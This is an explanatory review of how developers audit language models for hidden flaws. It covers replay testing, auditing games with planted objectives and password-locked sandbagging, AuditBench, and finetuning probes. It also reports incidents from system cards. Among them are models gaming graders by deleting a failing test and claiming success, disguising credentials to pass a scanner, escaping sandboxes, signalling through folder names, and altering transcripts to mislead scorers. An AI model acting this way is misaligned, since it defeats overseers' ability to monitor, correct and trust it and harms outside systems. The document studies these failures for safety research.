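An agent that edits files and sends requests over a network is harder to replay than a chat. The files and websites have changed since the original task, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI addresses this by having another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

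The simulating model received the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. When the simulating model had none of these aids, the judge mistook the simulation for the real ending 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones.

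People outside OpenAI lack its private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024 from participants who agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. The method is much less accurate with public data than with OpenAI's own data, but it is better than guessing.

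### What replay cannot show

Replay is poor at finding rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has less than a 10% chance of including an example. Testers could oversample conversations that seem likely to go wrong and correct for the bias, but they would need some idea of which ones those are. Red-teaming and adversarial audits remain the better tools for finding rare, severe harms.

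The standard method also generates only one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to that reply or where the conversation would go. In preliminary experiments with chats, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The limitation matters more in long tasks, where an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI concluded from its incidents with long-running models that a monitor has to evaluate the outcome a sequence of actions is working toward. A simulated ending to an old task can test for this kind of harm only if the simulation runs long enough, but the further the new model departs from the old one's path, the less the original record helps to keep the simulated tools realistic.

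Forecasts made by replaying old conversations apply only to the kinds of use those conversations contain. If a new model has new abilities or tools, people will use it in ways that no earlier user tried. The grader can also miss bad behavior. Detecting deception, for example, often depends on reading the model's reasoning. A model that hid its intentions there would get a low forecast and then, after release, a low measured rate that appeared to confirm it.

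Most work on realism assumes that a model behaves normally unless it sees signs of a test. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) considers a deceptive model that does the reverse, and behaves as if someone is testing it until it is certain that it's in real use. This model would be even harder to catch, because removing the signs of a test would have no effect on it. It might wait for something that no replay can contain, such as news from after its own release.

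Brazilek and Ornament propose making real use look more like a test, so that the model is never certain whether it is being tested. Test designers usually try to do the opposite, making tests look more like real use. The idea remains a proposal. If it worked, it would restrain a deceptive model only while the model was unsure, and it would not reveal that the model was deceptive.

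## Experiments that compare the methods on models with known hidden behavior

When an audit of a released model finds nothing, usually nobody can tell whether the model has no flaw or the audit missed one. Researchers avoid this problem by using model organisms, which are models they train to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, investigators who haven't been told the flaw search for it. The organizers know what it is, so they can count how often each method finds it.

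They can also count false alarms, but only if the game includes benign models. Both counts affect how much a clean audit is worth. Let π be the probability that a model is flawed before the audit, s the share of flawed models that the audit catches, and f the share of benign models that it wrongly flags. If the audit doesn't flag the model, the probability that it is flawed becomes

π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

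Suppose π is 10%. If an audit with no false alarms catches 90% of flawed models, a model it doesn't flag has a 1.1% probability of being flawed. If it catches only 35%, that probability is 6.7%. If an audit flags benign models as often as flawed ones, the probability stays at 10%.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran an auditing game that later studies have copied. They trained a model to exploit reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. To do this, they invented about 50 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or to answers that end with a movie recommendation. The model learned to cater to these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who noticed one of the biases in its answers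 still had to work out the objective behind it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the model's hidden objective. With so few teams, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by looking at which sparse autoencoder features were active. Doing so was easier than it would be in most audits, because Marks and colleagues had trained their autoencoder on the documents that described the invented biases.

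Black-box methods also produced clues. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when the model continued a third-person description of an AI assistant's odd behavior. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first method, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of getting at least one clue, and would then have to recognize it.

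Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, for which they rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. On their version, both black-box methods failed almost completely. *Split Personality Training* (2026) likewise reports that the rebuilt model admitted to exploiting reward models 0% of the time in a baseline test. An ordinary autoencoder contained a feature that became active when the model catered to a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and Sheshadri and colleagues found it using prompts from the model's training data. They ran no blind game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know the objective.

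Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeat of the original game with AI agents, which can play many times without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often fixated on an early guess. A system that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded 42% of the time. Four independent attempts at 13% would give a 43% chance of at least one success, which suggests that the agents made many of the same mistakes or that pooling lost some correct answers. The agents' successes relied heavily on interpretability tools and a search of the training data. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

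### A game about sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. This game was harder because it included benign models. A model sandbags when it performs below its true ability in a test, which could lead a developer to release it without knowing how dangerous it is.

A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged on at least one task unless the input contained a password. With the password they scored at least ten percentage points higher, which proved they had the ability. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompting and deception probes. They could compare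 each model with a weaker one they knew was benign. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability they assigned to each model sandbagging.

| Model | True behavior | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
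| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. The team wrote in its report, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Someone flipping a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time, so the score doesn't prove that the methods were worse than guessing. The team's stated probabilities were probably also too extreme, because winning required it to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%.

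The mistakes are more informative than the score. Cedar's wrong answers looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Yew was the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team found its behavior suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts thought the model's 49.9% accuracy was so close to half that it might be deliberate.

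Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried many system prompts to see whether any would raise a model's scores, including Bible verses, which should not help an honest model. Some benign models improved more than Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts.

The probes gave better evidence, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them because it had no good way to tell true signals from false ones during the game. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tasks, but double negatives also raised the scores, and Maple looked deceptive because the team had compared it with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. Analysis after the game showed that a larger set would have cleared Maple, but that the probes could not have caught Oak.

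### Training as a third kind of test

Training-based elicitation is neither static inspection nor ordinary behavioral testing, because the examiner changes the model and observes how its behavior changes. A model that lacks an ability should gain little from one worked example, whereas a model that is hiding the ability may need only a small push to show it. The evidence is therefore the gain

g = (accuracy after training) − (accuracy before training).

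For each task, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, trained the suspect model on it many times, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's gains were large and roughly matched how much it had been sandbagging. Its scores were always higher after training than with the password.

The team ran out of time before it could do this for Oak's hacking task. Oak's hacking score did not rise after training on other tasks, so the team became less suspicious and changed its correct answer to a wrong one. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on a single demonstration of the hacking task, and its score rose by about 35 points. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so the training revealed a hidden ability but overstated its size.

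A single demonstration restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it also raised some benign models' scores. Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained ten on one set of reasoning problems. Ten points was the smallest gap that counted as sandbagging in this game. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because their opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

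These false alarms matter less to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. If training brings out its full ability, the developer can plan safeguards for that ability without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution, even though it can't reliably identify which models are sandbagging.

The precaution works only where someone can correctly demonstrate the same task, which may be impossible for open-ended research. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not restore performance here, although it had worked in some earlier studies. A model that understood what was happening might also perform well during training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that responds to a password may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags to achieve a goal.

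### AuditBench

*AuditBench* uses thousands of small auditing games instead of one difficult one. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behavior in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with invented documents that described it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

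The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. By default, it could only chat with the model and set its system prompt. The researchers tested 13 configurations, most of which added one tool. They ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for about 11,600 runs. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any of them was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Two other black-box tools with helper models reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, the three techniques did no better than chat alone.

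White-box tools helped on only some models. On models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned their behavior from demonstrations. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Across all 56 models, these gains and losses roughly cancel out.

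The success rate of the best black-box tool also depended heavily on the type of model. The tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

A tool that performs poorly on average can still find behavior that other tools miss. Summaries of conversations by Petri, the automated auditor, lowered the agent's overall success rate to 30.9%. But with these summaries, the agent detected models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone.

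### From a clue to a finding

A tool helps only if the investigator uses it and understands the result. The chance of success through a tool is roughly

P(agent uses it well) × P(it surfaces a clue) × P(agent draws the right conclusion).

Each factor is conditional on the previous step succeeding. Testing a tool by itself measures only the middle factor. If an agent used a perfect tool well in one run out of three and understood half of the clues, the tool would lead to a finding in one run out of six. Sheshadri and colleagues call this loss the tool-to-agent gap, and they found problems at every step.

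Agents often left good tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. When they could write the beginning of the model's answer, they often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. The helper models improved results largely because they generated varied inputs without relying on the agent to think of them.

Other tools distracted agents from better lines of inquiry. Steering a model toward honesty often made it admit to flaws it didn't have, and agents then investigated these false leads. Agents with this tool succeeded in only 22.3% of runs overall. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model themselves about a third as often.

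Relevant clues did not always lead the agent to the right idea. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The agent saw autoencoder features about the format of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code. By contrast, for a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent saw features about regulation and asked about policy. It then identified the behavior in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 without the autoencoder. Three other tools did better on that model, with 14 or 15 successes each.

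Summarizing test results can also obscure evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three Claude models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it. They added two benign models and had an automated agent produce about 2,100 transcripts. The agent flagged sabotage in nearly all the individual transcripts where it occurred, but its final reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The benign models also behaved badly at times, which made their averages hard to tell apart from the saboteurs'. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

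### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind training-based elicitation to what a model tends to do. A model that already has a hidden behavior should need less training to show it openly. The examiner trains the model on obvious examples of the suspected behavior, but lets only a randomly chosen fraction p of the trainable parameters change. If p is too small, no model learns the behavior, and if it is too large, every model does. At intermediate values, a model that already has the behavior should learn it faster than one that doesn't.

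Let e(p) be how strongly the model shows the behavior after training with fraction p. The method compares the restricted result with the result of unrestricted training:

R(p) = e(p) / e(1).

A high R at a small p suggests that the suspect model already had the behavior. Some behaviors are easier to learn than others, so the examiner repeats the test on a model believed to lack the behavior, or on the suspect model with examples of behaviors it is believed to lack.

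Kane and colleagues first trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. For example, one gave in to flawed arguments, and another ignored dangers the user had mentioned. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from benign versions trained on similar conversations. Fine-tuning with p = 5% distinguished all five pairs.

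They then tested AuditBench models built from Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama. They first screened 13 models for behavior strong enough to measure with the right prompt. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of such prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Seven passed, and the method distinguished all seven from the original, most clearly with p between 10% and 20%.

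The training examples did not have to match the hidden behavior exactly. For the model that was skeptical of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks and favored rapid release. An examiner could therefore start with a rough suspicion, without knowing what triggers the behavior.

But seven successes out of seven are compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%. The screening also removed models with weak or subtle behavior, including the one that secretly favored Russia. The comparison model was the original Qwen, which had not gone through AuditBench's training. A benign model with similar training, like the ones in the first experiment, would have been a stricter control. Kane and colleagues did not establish error rates or test the method in a realistic audit.

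### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies. "Not measured" means the study did not report how often the method would flag a benign model.

| Study | What the investigators could use | Target | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Several tools, including an autoencoder | One model with a hidden objective | 3 of 4 teams | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Transcripts, prompting, probes | 2 sandbaggers, 3 benign models | 1 of 2 caught | 3 of 3 |
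| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | The same, plus training | The same five models | 1 of 2 caught | 2 of 3 |
| *AuditBench*, default | Chat | 56 models, 14 behaviors | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | Chat, plus text completion with a helper model | The same 56 models | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |
| *AuditBench*, white-box tools | Chat, plus activations | The same 56 models | About the same as chat alone | Not measured |
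| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated audit and a human reader | 3 open saboteurs, 2 benign models | 3 of 3 caught | 0 of 2 |
| Kane and colleagues | Training and examples of the suspected behavior | 7 screened AuditBench models | 7 of 7 distinguished | Not measured |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments comes from differences in the models they tested. Autoencoders contributed to success in the game run by Marks and colleagues but added little in *AuditBench*. The model in the game had learned about its biases from documents, and white-box tools in *AuditBench* also helped most on models trained on documents. The game's autoencoder had the further advantage of being trained on the same documents as the model. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs did not try to hide their sabotage, while Cedar's mistakes looked innocent.

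The tasks also differed between the studies. Kane and colleagues had to confirm a suspicion, which is much easier than working out an unknown behavior. In Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty experiment, black-box auditors found nothing until they had the politician's name. In *AuditBench*, the agent started without a suspicion but had ten guesses, so a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. A company deciding whether to release a model would need to know which of the ten was right.

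The investigators' skill matters too. *AuditBench* used a small model as its investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may depend less on aids such as the helper models. People have biases, as the suspicion of Yew showed. Still, the human reader in Treutlein and colleagues' game succeeded where the automated summary failed.

A careless method can look good if it is tested only on flawed models. An auditor who called every model a sandbagger would have caught both of Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers, and the blue team came close to doing that in the first phase. In an easier trial game, where the benign models had no distracting habits, the team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. Testing only flawed models gives the detection rate s but not the false-alarm rate f, and the value of a clean audit depends on both.

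### Do implanted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually implant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 such model organisms with those of their original models, and the differences revealed the subject of the extra training. A flaw that emerged during ordinary training on varied data would probably leave weaker and more scattered traces. If so, success on model organisms overstates how well the tools would work on real models.

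Szablewski and colleagues implanted the same harmless quirks in models in different ways, such as a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tried several tools for finding the quirks, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, the oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time, but only 10.8% of the time for models that had picked up the quirk during a normal stage of their training.

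No simple correction makes up for this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing unrelated data into the finetuning data to make model organisms more realistic. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two in equal amounts, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. All the models had only about a billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

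Implanting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models that each followed a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. The models' scores for conversation quality had dropped to 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Models given the same rules by a different training method stayed much closer to the original.

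The logit lens, one of the interpretability tools, translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they would produce if they went straight to the output. In a set of 19 other model organisms, it revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. So a tool might fail on a damaged model organism and still work on a healthy model with the same flaw. Errors in these experiments can make auditing look harder than it is, as well as easier.

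Cedar and Oak learned directly when to sandbag by giving worse answers, and may not have understood more broadly that they were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues think a model that reasoned about its strategy might be easier to catch, because the reasoning could appear in its writing or activations. It might also be harder to catch, because it could adapt to the auditor's methods.

The most direct check is to try a method on flaws that nobody planted. Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model, tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. Kane and colleagues found that Gemma recovered this behavior with 15% to 25% of the trainable parameters, while two models from other developers needed more. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot. With p = 5%, R was 0.64 for this behavior and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard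 drugs, which an earlier automated search had failed to trigger. But they did not compare Qwen with another model, so false claims about running code may be easier to learn than the other two behaviors.

These cases are encouraging, but in both, someone had already found the flaw by testing. For flaws that nobody has found yet, researchers don't know which kind of model organism is the best guide. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the models to have the same hidden behaviors.

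## Evidence from released models and real incidents

Models in real use have flaws that nobody planted, so studying them avoids the main weakness of model organisms, but nobody has a complete list of those flaws to score an audit against. A confirmed failure proves that every method that had passed the model missed something. It doesn't give a detection rate, because no one can count the failures that all the methods missed.

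Developers also choose which failures to publish. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, and the number of reports doesn't show how often the models misbehaved.

### Unspoken test awareness in Claude models

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and safety, describes an early case of a developer examining behavior and internals together before a release. The model often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to that recognition and repeated the behavioral tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of them, which suggested that its good scores had partly depended on recognizing tests.

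Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also measured awareness that the model didn't express. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It judged the model to be its best-aligned so far but probably also its riskiest, because a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong.

The measurements came from Anthropic's automated audit, in which an investigator model runs 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios. One session can contain dozens of conversations, and the model under study sees each one separately. Anthropic first removed the transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned evaluation or monitoring. A tool called an activation verbalizer then turned the model's activations at the start of each reply into a short description, as natural language autoencoders do. Another model checked these descriptions for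 signs that the model was aware of being evaluated, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

| What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Replies in the audit | 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unspoken; 9.4% were ambiguous |
| Separate conversations in the audit | 28.7% contained unspoken awareness |
| Whole audit sessions | More than half contained some awareness |
| About 2,700 replies in real Claude Code sessions | 0.3% showed unspoken awareness; none showed spoken awareness |

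The card's summary figure of about 29% of transcripts matches the count by conversation. The count by session may be too high because some sessions ended with a "debrief" that discussed evaluation openly.

The low figure for real sessions is evidence that the verbalizer doesn't report awareness indiscriminately. If its false alarm rate were the same in the audit, false alarms would account for only a small part of the 7.6%. Anthropic cautions, though, that real sessions with higher stakes might produce more false alarms. It also built a probe as a second measure, but the probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the true rate of awareness is uncertain.

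A model that notices 28.7% of its tests could misbehave in the rest at up to 1.4 times the overall rate testers observe, provided the tests it notices are otherwise like the others. But the model noticed tests especially often in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes work with a lot of autonomy, and discovering wrongdoing. The results are therefore weakest as evidence about some of the situations that matter most, although Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores in those scenarios.

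In one example that both tools flagged, a simulated user of an illegal marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety evaluation. The refusal was correct either way, but nothing in the transcript suggested that the model was treating the exchange as a test.

### Suppressing the awareness

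Anthropic repeated the audit on an early version of Mythos Preview while subtracting directions linked to awareness from its activations, to find out whether awareness changed behavior. Researchers derived three such directions from sets of paired prompts. One set contrasted agents that recognize a test with agents that don't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored output, and the third drew a contrast between agents that behave differently when watched and agents that don't. The subtraction was about a tenth of the size of a typical activation, roughly the largest possible before the model's output became strange. As a control, they also subtracted directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

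Suppressing the awareness directions made the model mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even under suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

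The audit had therefore made this version look somewhat more resistant to misuse than it was. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model had no hidden tendency to deceive. Although the model mentioned being tested less often, it may still have recognized tests without saying so, and it may have represented them in a way that none of the three directions captured.

Anthropic routinely includes such analyses in its system cards. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, it describes the rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders as "significant", as they were for Opus 4.8, and measures the kinds of awareness in more detail. Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. The later Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs of evaluation awareness in 43% of audit conversations, so its rate of misbehavior when unaware could be up to 1.8 times the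 observed rate.

### Concealment and reasoning about graders

In a few internal sessions, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid what they had done. Anthropic examined the activations in two of these sessions.

In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it created a workaround that would erase itself afterward. A comment in its code gave an innocent reason for the erasure, that it would keep later file comparisons clean. But features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time, and the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Without this internal evidence, a reader might have believed the comment.

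In the other session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It then submitted the leaked number with a margin of error that it had widened to look "tight but not implausibly tight". Here, the model's written reasoning revealed the concealment. Its activations showed no suspicious features when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident.

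These case studies cover sessions already known to have gone wrong, so they don't show how often the same signals appear in sessions where nothing went wrong. When Anthropic used similar features to search training transcripts, it had to discard groups in which the model was only reading about wrongdoing or writing fiction about it.

An active feature doesn't necessarily push the model toward the behavior it represents. In a session where the model searched for login credentials, weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" led the model to work by ordinary means instead. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model recognized the danger and refused. A monitor that treated the feature as a simple measure of bad intent would have been misleading.

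Anthropic also found cases during training in which the model seemed to reason about its grader without writing that reasoning down. In one task, the model was supposed to avoid macros (small automated scripts). It used them anyway and added an unused variable to indicate that it hadn't. The verbalizer's output described this as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion.

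The verbalizer found references to a grader at about 10% of the word pieces in the deletion task, but a sparse autoencoder found none. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. Without ground truth, nobody can confirm this. Anthropic also didn't test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did. In both tasks, however, an ordinary check of the files could have exposed the violation without anyone needing to know the model's motives.

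### What a day of testing missed

Before staff could use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of the first usable version, using about a dozen kinds of assessment. These included a scaled-up automated audit, a version of that audit with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed, checks for sandbagging, and a replay of a week of real coding requests. The review found no coherent misaligned goals.

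The most concerning behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use. In one incident, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for all users. In another, it published internal material against the user's wishes. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the misses. Its automated auditor cannot easily simulate very long sessions, only a small group could use the model during the review, and the deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. The worst behavior was also rare, so a short review was unlikely to contain an example.

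During training, the model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, but Anthropic didn't know how this would carry over to real use. Once the company knew which behavior to look for, it used simple text searches to find training examples that had reinforced some of it. An inspector could in principle have found those examples earlier, but the searches used phrases and commands taken from the misbehavior itself.

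### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI paused internal use of a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the failures that led to the pause.

In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its operators told it to post results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to prevent outside access, and then submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

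Someone who read both sets of instructions beforehand could have noticed the conflict, and removing it might have prevented this incident. A security review might also have found the weak point in the sandbox. But neither check would have shown how persistently the model would try to escape.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained a login credential. The model split the credential into disguised pieces and reassembled them when the code ran. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Anyone who read the whole session could have seen this, but OpenAI's controls checked each action separately.

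After adding a monitor that follows whole sessions, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every program the model could stop on that machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

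The blogger thezvi warns in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that repeatedly patching the latest failure can leave the underlying problem in place. OpenAI did more than add filters. For example, after finding that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, it trained this model to remember them better. Still, a few weeks without serious incidents can't show that the underlying problem is gone, especially if the remaining failures are rare.

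### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models were told that their environment was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

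Static inspection could have prevented these break-ins. An examiner who compared the network settings with the instructions would have found that they did not match, whatever the model's weights contained. A test that tried to reach an outside website would have revealed the same error.

The break-ins also revealed model behavior that was not recorded in any configuration file. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Unlike a model that behaves well only in tests, these models did harm because they treated a real situation as a test.

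### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security weaknesses, and looked for the solutions. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence.

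| Date | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared server, and some forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the server to communicate |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 5 | An alert followed the server's failure, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control | OpenAI shut down the server, added protections and resumed tests on July 7 |
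| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and found its models' role on July 20 |

The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release audit of finished models would not have covered it. The other model was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, which approval of the commercial product would not have covered.

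Inspection could have removed some of the causes. The shared server supplied software packages, and many agents had the same credential for it. The credential let them leave files there, so they could use the server as a message board without exploiting a security flaw. An examiner who read the permissions could have seen this. But after OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new tasks in early July, agents soon found a way to leave messages in folder names instead.

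Reading the tasks would also have helped. In May, one agent needed online files to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access, and it responded by attacking the server. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An inspector can look for this kind of fault in rewards and training transcripts.

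The escape to the internet depended on previously unknown flaws in the server's software, which a review of OpenAI's settings wouldn't have revealed. A reviewer could still have asked whether agents with hacking skills should share a server with a route to the internet. OpenAI later removed the server from that environment.

Investigators then had to work out what the agents had done mostly from what the agents had written. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. By then, METR couldn't run the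 main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

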